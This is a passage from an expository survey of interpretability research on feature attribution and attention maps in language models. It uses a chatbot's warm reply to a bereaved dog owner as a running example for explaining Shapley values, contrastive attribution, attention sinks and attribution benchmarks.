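The log-odds score compares one reply with another, which is useful for more than tone. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) consider a model that completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" in particular.

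Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model preferred the target word to a specific alternative, which they call the foil. The contrastive version of input times gradient is

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} \big[q(\text{target} \mid x) - q(\text{foil} \mid x)\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. Anything that helps both words equally cancels out. With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog", and with "walking" as the foil it highlights "stop". The same subtraction works for leave-one-out.

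The foil determines which aspect of tone the map explains. After "I'm so", contrasting "sorry" with "glad" addresses why the reply is sad and not happy, and most of the attribution would probably go to "died". Contrasting the openings "I'm so sorry" and "You could" addresses why the model consoles before it advises, and "Be warm" might score higher there. With "Oh, that's heartbreaking" as the foil, the map would explain the choice of words between two equally warm replies, not the choice of tone.

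Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attribution on grammar, where the right evidence is known. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". On two open models, contrastive scores generally matched such evidence better than ordinary scores, which in some cases did no better than random numbers. No comparable rule determines which word makes a reply warm, so this result supports contrastive attribution in general but does not validate any particular map of tone.

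They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words a model had favoured. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4 percent of the time. Contrastive maps raised accuracy from 64.0 to 65.6 percent for input times gradient and from 63.1 to 64.6 percent for leave-one-out. These gains were statistically significant but small. For leave-one-out, the share of explanations that students called useful rose much more, from 46.5 to 64.9 percent.

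### Two cues for one warm reply

After choosing a tone score, a researcher must still choose an attribution formula. In the conversation about the dog's bed, the instruction "Be warm and brief" and the sad news could each have made the reply warm. Suppose someone runs the model many times with and without each cue, replacing the sad news with a neutral message about an old dog bed. The invented chances of a warm reply are as follows.

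| | Neutral message | Sad news |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to be warm | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Instruction to be warm | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full prompt and removes one cue at a time. Removing the instruction lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.70, so the instruction scores 0.20. Removing the sad news instead lowers it to 0.80, so the news scores 0.10.

A cue's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders in which the cues could be added. The instruction raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.80 if it is added first and from 0.70 to 0.90 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.45. The news raises the chance by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.35.

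Both sets of scores are correct. The leave-one-out score means that if a developer removed the instruction, replies to this message would be warm 20 percentage points less often. Shapley values instead divide the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90 between the cues, and the two shares, 0.45 and 0.35, add up to 0.80.

The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.30. The missing 0.50 is overlap, meaning warmth that either cue could have produced without the other. Leave-one-out assigns this overlap to neither cue, because when one is removed, the other still produces it. The Shapley method assigns half of it to each, raising their scores from 0.20 to 0.45 and from 0.10 to 0.35. The even split is a convention, and no experiment on the model could show that it is the correct one.

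Using one set of scores to answer the other question leads to mistakes. In a product without the instruction, the news would raise the chance of a warm reply from 0.10 to 0.70, but a developer who saw that the news scored 0.10 might conclude that this chatbot hardly responds to bereavement. A developer who mistook the instruction's Shapley value for the effect of deleting it would expect a drop of 45 points, when the actual drop is 20. With only two cues, it is better to publish all four chances so that readers can calculate the differences themselves.

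### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

People often also want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot reliably answer such questions. They call a method linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

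The theorem concerns someone who looks at a feature's score and tries to tell which of two behaviours the model shows near the actual input. For example, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

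Call one of the two behaviours the alarm case. Sensitivity is the probability that the person raises the alarm when they should, specificity is the probability that they don't raise it when they shouldn't, and both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the description. Then, however the person interprets the score,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always raising the alarm gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem means that no rule for reading the score can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

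Suppose, for example, that a chatbot's only feature is a warmth dial, which the developer has set to 1, and that the baseline is 0. Two versions of the chatbot both have an average warmth rating of 0.2 at 0 and 0.7 at 1. In version A, the rating is still rising at 1. In version B, it peaked at 0.8 at a lower setting and is now falling, perhaps because the replies have become cloying. With only one feature, completeness forces the score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both versions. The developer therefore can't tell from the score whether turning the dial up would raise the warmth rating, as it would in A, or lower it, as it would in B.

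Versions that behave identically near 1 can also have different scores because they differ at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise both cases by proving that, for any local behaviour and any score, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with that behaviour and that score.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that real training might never produce the models for which attribution scores mislead. First, they show that in a family of simple polynomial models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time on average. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets. None of the datasets contained text, so how badly these methods do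 on language remains open.

The theorem also covers only part of the tone problem. An instruction that is either present or absent has no small neighbourhood, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features only if these take more than a few values. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Shapley values in the dog example. It doesn't apply to leave-one-out either, because that method isn't complete. It does matter for Integrated Gradients on token vectors, and for anyone who wants to use a score to predict the effect of slightly sadder wording.

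They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They prove that this works for checking whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if its output can't change too abruptly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. One could apply the same approach to the warmth dial by setting it to 1.1 and rating the replies, or to a message by writing milder and sadder versions and sampling replies to each. This is slow, but it directly measures the effect of a change in wording.

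Nguyen found that the completeness theorem does not always apply to Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof requires $f$ to be continuous, and OLMoE is not continuous because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. Along the path from the baseline to the actual input, the router switches from one set of MLPs to another, causing jumps in the output that the gradients do not capture.

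Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output. On 60 of the questions, the median gap was 56 percent of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen froze the router's choices, the gap fell steadily, from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200.

Integrated Gradients isn't complete on this model, so the theorem can't be used to prove that it can fail here. That doesn't make the method trustworthy, and without completeness its scores lose the identity that gave them a clear meaning. Their ranking still beat random rankings for 91 percent of answer tokens in deletion tests, so completeness is evidently a poor guide to whether a method's highest-scored words matter.

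### Several explanations for one computation

A Shapley value is a definite number once someone has chosen the parts, the baseline and the tone score. People usually want to use it to explain how the model works, but several explanations can fit the same evidence.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that produce the right answers without the rest. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another, but all passed the same tests.

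Preferring simple explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from this kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models learn a vast range of tasks, so they might be more constrained than these small networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over, but they argue that anyone who believes it disappears in large models should show why.

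The same group's *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem. Underspecification means there are too few observations to decide between explanations. It mainly affects methods such as feature attribution, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation one accepts. Overdetermination means a model has several mechanisms, each sufficient for the same behaviour. It mainly affects experiments that remove internal parts, because one mechanism can take over when another is gone, and the remedy is to run more targeted interventions. Like Nguyen, the group asks researchers to state what they are explaining, what forms an explanation may take, and how they measure its errors. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them.

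*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model called BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict the label from that activity. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to correct for, which is a good reason to compare any claim about emotion inside a model with the same analysis of an untrained one.

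The dog example shows how extra runs can narrow the possibilities. Someone who knows only that the chance of a warm reply is 0.10 with neither cue and 0.90 with both can't tell whether the instruction alone caused the increase, the news alone did, both were necessary, or either was nearly enough. Running the model with each cue alone gives 0.80 and 0.70, which fits only the last explanation. Those two runs don't show which heads or neurons turned the cues into warm words, and many explanations could still fit at that level.

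## Experiments that change attention and watch the output

If an attention map explains a model's output, changing the attention should change the output. In 2019 three teams tested this on text classifiers and disagreed about what the results meant. Most of these models were recurrent networks, with one or two layers of attention between the part that reads the text and the part that chooses a label. A researcher can overwrite the final attention weights in such a model and leave everything else unchanged.

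### One film review, two attention maps

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a model to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model gave 0.01 to a review that called a film "a waste of time", and its attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that would produce the same rating. One set highlighted "was" and still gave 0.01. Someone who saw only the second map would attribute the low rating to "was".

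The search looks for the weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that differ most from the model's own weights $\alpha$ while barely moving the output:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(x, \tilde{\alpha}) - f(x, \alpha)| \le 0.01$$

JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In many texts, the search came close to the maximum. Even a random shuffle often made little difference, and for the film review the median change in the rating was 0.006. The main exception was a task that involved identifying diabetes from hospital records. A few words usually indicate that diagnosis, and when Jain and Wallace moved attention off them, the prediction changed.

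Changing attention probably has little effect on the output because a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention. By then, the vector at "was" can already encode that the review is negative. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradient scores supports this. On single sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.39 in the recurrent model and 0.69 in a simpler model where words could not exchange information.

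Gradient scores are not a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, so a low correlation with them doesn't by itself show that attention is a poor explanation. But on nearly every dataset, gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either did with attention. The point about mixing also counts against attention maps of today's chatbots, because a transformer mixes information between positions in every layer.

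### Removing the most-attended sentence

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer's own result, ignoring any mixing before that layer. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the others so they still added up to 1, and checked whether the label changed.

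Their main model attends to whole sentences in its last attention layer. Across four datasets of reviews and online questions, removing the most-attended sentence changed the model's predicted label in only 9 to 14 percent of texts. That sentence still mattered more than a random one. In 8 to 12 percent of texts, the label changed only when the most-attended sentence was removed, compared with 1 to 3 percent where it changed only when the random one was removed.

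Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Messages about grief are often redundant too. If a reply stays warm after one sad sentence loses its attention weight, that sentence may still have been enough on its own to make the reply warm.

Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the most attended, until the model's label changed, and compared this with removing them in an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Attention roughly matched or beat gradients only in models without such mixing.

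They doubted that their test would work for language generation, where almost any intervention changes some word. Replacing the label with a tone score would help, but a researcher would then have to decide how large a drop in warmth counts as a change.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 weights and has to keep only one output number steady, and it would be surprising if it failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

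"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of its own. The simplest forced the model to attend to every word equally. The model's F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on long film reviews and hardly at all on two news-sorting tasks. The paper excluded the news tasks from the debate with the remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This check is useful for any attention map and takes little effort.

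They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention maps vary from that change alone. The maps stayed fairly similar on short review sentences but varied a lot on the records of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records were less remarkable than they seemed.

To make the original search fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to imitate the old one's predictions while attending to different words. On short reviews, the new model's F1 was 0.823, close to the old model's 0.831, and its attention differed from the old model's by an average JSD of 0.51. On long reviews, the difference was 0.41, with no loss of performance. Searching separately for each text had exaggerated how much attention can change, but a working model can still make the same predictions with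 a quite different attention map.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights would be useful to another model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation, and used the attention weights to set how much each word counted.

| Source of the weights | F1, short reviews | F1, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 |
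| Original attention model | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved performance most, and the imitator's weights made it much worse. Ordinary training had evidently directed attention to words that carry sentiment by themselves. The imitator classified reviews just as well while attending to words that were useless in isolation, presumably because their vectors held information from elsewhere in the review. An attention map can therefore be a good guide to the sentiment in a text without reliably showing how a particular model classified it.

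Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one. Neither side's experiments are evidence against attention as a source of plausible explanations. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the results should concern anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. A claim about what caused a tone requires such an account.

Attention may also be easy to swap only in tasks with few possible answers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train the same kind of imitator for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different attention patterns. Generated text has far more possible outputs than either task, so different attention would probably change the wording of a reply.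 It might not change the tone, because many wordings are equally warm and a tone score is a single number, much like the rating of a film review.

### Words that push the other way

Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight can't show whether a word makes a result more or less likely. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often high weights mislead in this way. They removed or replaced the part of the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became more confident in its original answer. It did for 31 percent of restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, 28 percent of news articles and 40 percent of questions about images.

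One of the Yelp reviews contained a positive phrase, "good service", and a negative one, "horrible garbage". The model judged the review negative, and the attention map marked both phrases as reasons for that judgement.

Negation causes the same trouble in a message to a chatbot. Suppose a user writes "I'm not angry, just tired", and consider how one attention head affects a score for how angry the reply sounds. To a first approximation, each token's contribution is its attention weight times the push of its value vector:

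$$\text{change in score} = \sum_j a_j \, c_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $c_j$ is how far its value vector would move the score if that token received all the attention. Suppose "angry" has a weight of 0.5 and a $c_j$ of +2, "not" has a weight of 0.3 and a $c_j$ of −3, and the other tokens have no effect. The total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, so the effects of the two words almost cancel. The attention map still shows "angry" in the deepest colour, and most readers would take it as the source of any irritation in the reply.

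An attention map can also mislead without any cancelling. In "not angry", an earlier layer can copy the negation into the vector at "angry". That vector's push might then be −1, so "angry" would make the reply calmer. If the attention weight is still 0.5, the map gives "angry" the same colour as in "I'm angry."

Liu and colleagues found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the share of misleading cases from 31 to 2 percent on Yelp and from 40 to 6 percent on the image questions. Multiplying by the length of the value vector did not solve the problem, because neither the weight nor the length can be negative. Misleading cases became more common as the researchers added layers, and the gradient method did worse on transformers than on simpler models, so the share for a chatbot would probably be higher than 2 percent.

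A positive or negative sign also can't be interpreted until someone has chosen a tone score. In a customer-service chatbot, the word "angry" might push the reply towards an apology, which would give the word a positive score for contrition and a negative one for irritation.

### Attention sinks

A further difficulty is that generative transformers often place large attention weights on the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what those tokens mean. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that the weights in each head must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere.

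*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured where attention goes while a language model writes empathetic replies. Averaged over layers and heads, 34.8 percent went to the marker that opens the text and 44.7 percent to template tokens, the fixed text that software wraps around each message. The reply so far received 14.7 percent, and the user's words received 5.8 percent.

Within that small share, emotional words received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words. In a hypothetical message of 20 tokens, two of them emotional, these averages would give each emotional token about 0.5 percent of the model's total attention and each other token about 0.27 percent. The two emotional tokens together would receive only about 1 percent, but a map that colours only the user's message, and sets its scale by the highest weight there, would show them in deep red.

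The 1 percent may still matter. A small weight on a long value vector can have more effect than a large weight on a short one, and a single head could carry most of the emotional information even if the average across heads looks unremarkable. But the colours on such a map depend heavily on what the software left out before drawing it.

Sinks can also distort measurements unrelated to emotion. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance. In a small Llama model, tokens exactly 100 places back seemed to receive 3.7 times as much attention as tokens 5 places back. They excluded this measurement because their sampling at that distance had picked up the beginning of the text.

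### Raising attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya then changed the attention given to function words, which they defined to include articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. One hypothesis is that these tokens relay information along a sentence. If they do so through attention, more attention to them should help a model use its context. The researchers added a constant bias $\delta$ to the raw comparison scores of function words before softmax, in every head and layer. With $\delta = 2$, they report that attention to function words rose by 16 to 24 percent. The effects below are in percentage points on their measure of how performance degrades with distance.

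| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Harmful, by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |

For OPT, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does, and that function words contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through the attention they receive.

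The experiment has an advantage over much of the earlier work because the researchers checked that attention had moved before they looked at the results. But they checked only at a distance of five tokens, and the change was puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a token's attention score before softmax multiplies its weight relative to unboosted tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A rise of only 16 to 24 percent would make sense if function words already had most of the attention, or if the average included words that had not received the bias. Either way, it is hard to know how strong the intervention was.

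A further experiment tested whether models could recall a name from earlier in a text when other names competed with it. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5 percent. OPT's attention also falls off more slowly with distance, so the model that kept more of its distant attention had better recall, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower. This counts against a simple link between attention and recall, but the spacing between the competing names also changed.

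Their most suggestive result came from adding commas. In GPT-2, inserting a comma at a likely clause boundary lowered the probability of a prediction 80 tokens away by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for a random word. In the larger Llama model, commas improved the rank of the correct word. A new comma gives the model another position where it can compute and store information, whereas a bias only makes it read more from existing positions. The random words went into random places, so position may explain part of the difference. Still, the idea that commas provide storage fits with other research that found sentiment stored at commas, which a reader of an attention map would probably dismiss as noise.

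These results are weak evidence about tone. The models are small, had no training as assistants, and processed English Wikipedia text. Two of them had only two seeds, and no task involved emotion. A uniform bias could also help in one head and do harm in another. Altering attention can still change a model's output, as it did when other researchers optimised the biases instead of fixing them in advance.

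Research on instruction following offers a more relevant design. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a model must answer 50 factual and subjective questions as if it felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. The intervention boosts attention to the instruction, and a classifier scores the emotion in the answer. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) describes a more selective boost, which acts only in chosen heads and on the content words those heads already weight most heavily, but its tasks involve recognising emotion in text.

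If the first design succeeded, and more attention to "as if you are feeling sadness" made answers sadder, then attention to the instruction would be one way to control the tone. The attention weights in an unboosted reply still might not show where its tone came from. To establish that they do, one would have to show that replies with different tones also differ in their attention.

### When the attention is the same and the output is not

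*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind, but with forbidden words instead of tone. Rana gave 2,500 prompts to the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each had an obvious one-word answer that the model was told not to use, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

Attention weights barely differed between failures, where the model used a forbidden word such as "Paris", and successes, where it avoided the word. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. Among prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, it received 1.1 percent of the attention in failures and 1.2 percent in successes, while "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both. An attention map of a failure could therefore seem to show that the model overlooked "Do not", even though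 a map of a success would look almost the same.

The difference between failures and successes showed up in parts of the computation that attention weights don't describe. Rana split the final score of the forbidden word into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP. In the last layer, the MLP raised the score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The gap between failures and successes was about seven times as large for the MLP as for attention.

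Such sums don't show what would happen if part of the computation changed, so Rana also used activation patching, copying internal activations from runs without the prohibition into runs with it. Where the model had obeyed the prohibition, replacing the residual stream after the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 on average. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed that probability by at most 0.10.

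Attention still matters, because information about the prohibition can reach the final position only through attention, perhaps in small steps over many layers. Rana averaged the weights over heads, which could hide a few important heads. The prompts also had one-word answers, and forbidding a single word can't rule out a tone. But an instruction such as "don't sound gloomy" has a similar structure, and could fail in a similar way while the attention map stayed the same.

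A map of a single warm reply is hard to interpret without maps of cold replies to similar messages. If the model writes "I'm so sorry" to one bereaved dog owner and "You could donate it" to another, and attends to "died" equally in both cases, the weight on "died" can't explain the difference in tone.

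## Tests of attribution methods where the answer can be checked

Nobody knows in advance which words in a prompt made a reply warm, so researchers can't check whether an attribution map of its tone is correct. They can instead test attribution methods on prompts where they have inserted the answer themselves. If a prompt includes a made-up password and the model repeats it, the model must have taken it from the sentence that states it, and a good attribution method should highlight that sentence.

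### A password in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, turned this idea into a test. They hide a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin" in a long passage about other things, such as taking earplugs to an island. A system prompt comes before the passage and a question about the password comes after it. Once the researchers have confirmed that the model answers "Yin", an attribution method scores every input token for its contribution to that word. The measure is the share of the scores that lands in the right places:

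$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt, password sentence and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

The results for Llama 2 7B, in percent, are as follows.

| Method | Basis of the scores | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | None | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Input times gradient | Gradient and token vector | 12.2 | 1.7 |
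| TDD | Word predictions read from internal vectors | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP | Approximate Shapley values | 17.7 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | Changes to attention | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | A linear model | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Attention bias optimisation | Learned changes to attention | 41.8 | 18.8 |

Zhang and colleagues developed the last method. On Mistral 7B with 10,000 tokens, it scored 15.4 percent, while the best of the other methods scored 5.6 percent. In an example map from AT2, much of the misplaced highlighting fell on punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of".

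The relevant parts' share of the total score fell with length because the number of irrelevant tokens grew, and together those tokens took most of the total. The relevant parts make up about 75 tokens at either length. AT2 gave each of them, on average, 3.3 times the score of a token in the irrelevant passage at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times at 4,000. A reader might still find the password by looking only for the highest-scoring words, but would be badly misled by adding up the scores by paragraph.

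The hit ratio can also overstate a method's accuracy because it counts the system prompt as relevant. A method that assigned all its attribution to "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would score 100 percent without finding the password.

### Does irrelevant text have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues treat every score on the irrelevant passage as an error because they assume, without testing it, that the passage has no influence on the output. The passage contains no information about the password, "Yin", but it could still change how probable "Yin" is, because its tokens compete for attention. Suppose one head gives the password a raw comparison score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The password then gets 60 percent of the head's attention if there are 100 other tokens, but less than 4 percent if there are 4,000.

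Dangal and Shakya's experiments are some evidence against the assumption, since inserting a random word lowered the probability of a later prediction in GPT-2. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a model can often perform well without much of its input. When they used AT2 scores to remove the least important tokens from a set of reading questions, Qwen3-14B answered 82.1 percent correctly with a tenth of the tokens removed and 81.2 percent with half removed. But accuracy would not change if the probability of a right answer fell from 0.99 to 0.90, and many attribution methods explain that probability.

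The assumption is therefore probably close to true about which answer the model gives, but less accurate about that answer's exact probability. Deleting the passage and measuring the probability of "Yin" again would check this directly. Even so, AT2's scores imply that the passage deserves 79 percent of the credit for "Yin", which is hard to believe, so the test exposes real errors.

A similar test of tone would have a bigger problem, because the filler text could also affect the tone. If someone hid "My dog died this morning" in four pages about furniture, those pages could easily make the reply more businesslike, and a map that highlighted them would then be partly right.

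### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the idea that a token matters to an output if more attention to it makes that output more likely. For the word "Yin", it works in four steps:

1. Give every input token $i$ an adjustable number $\alpha_i$, its bias, and add it to the token's raw comparison scores in every head and layer, before softmax.
2. Run the model with these biases and record the probability of "Yin".
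3. Adjust the biases little by little to reduce the loss below, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Use the final biases as the attribution scores.

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_{\text{bias}}(\text{Yin} \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term falls as "Yin" becomes more likely. In the second, $\sigma$ squeezes each bias into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for high values, so a token keeps a high bias only if it helps make "Yin" more likely. The researchers also tried a separate bias for each head and layer, but this made the search less stable and the scores no more accurate. They acknowledge that results can vary from run to run.

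A pruning test, which does not assume that any text is irrelevant, gives the method some support. After 95 percent of the tokens were removed from the reading questions, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2 percent correctly when the method's scores were used to choose which tokens to keep, compared with 36.2 percent when AT2 was used.

However, the scores show which tokens would support an output if the model attended to them more, and these aren't always the tokens that produced it. Suppose a chatbot overlooks the instruction "Be warm" and consoles the dog's owner only because of the sad news. More attention to the instruction would make the condolence even more likely, so the method could highlight the instruction although it had no effect on the reply.

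The researchers also gave the model three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and it tended to answer with whichever came first. As they increased a bias added to the second password's sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to about 40 percent and overtook that of "Yin", which changed the model's answer.

This fits with Dangal and Shakya's failure to improve models by boosting attention to all function words. Suppose one attention head assigns a weight of 0.2 to "Yin", 0.1 to "Vin" and 0.4 to function words, with the rest on other tokens. Adding 2 to the raw score of "Vin" raises its weight to 0.45 and lowers that of "Yin" to 0.12. Adding 2 to the scores of the function words instead lowers "Yin" to 0.06 and "Vin" to 0.03, so "Yin" still gets twice as much weight as "Vin". A boost can change the outcome when it favours one of two competing cues, which boosting every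 "the" and comma does not do.

Zhang and colleagues had similar success with arithmetic. They collected 50 problems that a model got wrong by overlooking a word such as "remaining", chose the crucial words by hand, and raised the attention to them. The model then solved 45. A prompt with "Be warm" in one place and "Be professional" in another resembles the conflicting passwords, so extra attention to one instruction might well change the tone. As with other boosts, this change wouldn't show what caused the original tone.

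### From passwords to film reviews

The evidence for a password is in one sentence, whereas the evidence that a film review is negative is usually spread throughout the review. The sadness of a message about a death is often spread throughout the message in the same way.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on both kinds of task. The paper's own method starts from the direction in the final layer that raises the target word's score. It uses linear approximations to carry this direction backwards through the layers, then compares the result with each input token's vector.

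They test each method by deletion and sufficiency, replacing the removed tokens' vectors with zeros. The totals below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each is the probability of the correct word when the model is given only the highest-scored tokens minus its probability when the model is given only the others, summarised over different numbers of tokens. Higher is better.

| Method | Reading questions (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
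|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Attention, last layer | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, averaged | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass, which splits the model's computation into contributions from each input, did about as well as Integrated Gradients on the reading questions but worse than random scores on the reviews. So a method's success at finding answers in a passage seems to be a poor guide to its performance on sentiment. Jantsch and colleagues say the methods generally did worse on the reviews because sentiment is spread over many tokens. If they are right, the methods should have similar trouble with tone.

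Attention had the second-highest total in each column, which is better than its critics might expect. But the model answered with one word, so there was only one position from which to read the attention weights, whereas a consoling reply has one for every token.

### Words removed and words kept

Zeroing a token's vector leaves a gap that doesn't correspond to any word, rather than shortening the text. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this may create inputs unlike anything in the model's training. A film review reduced to "engrossing" and "never boring" is still easy to classify, but similar gaps in a bereaved user's message could disrupt a chatbot's reply, as could deleting "died".

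*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another problem, this time in a test designed to be gentler. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most of the gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores then scored higher for preserving the model's output, at 0.132 compared with 0.089 for the best established method.

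Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

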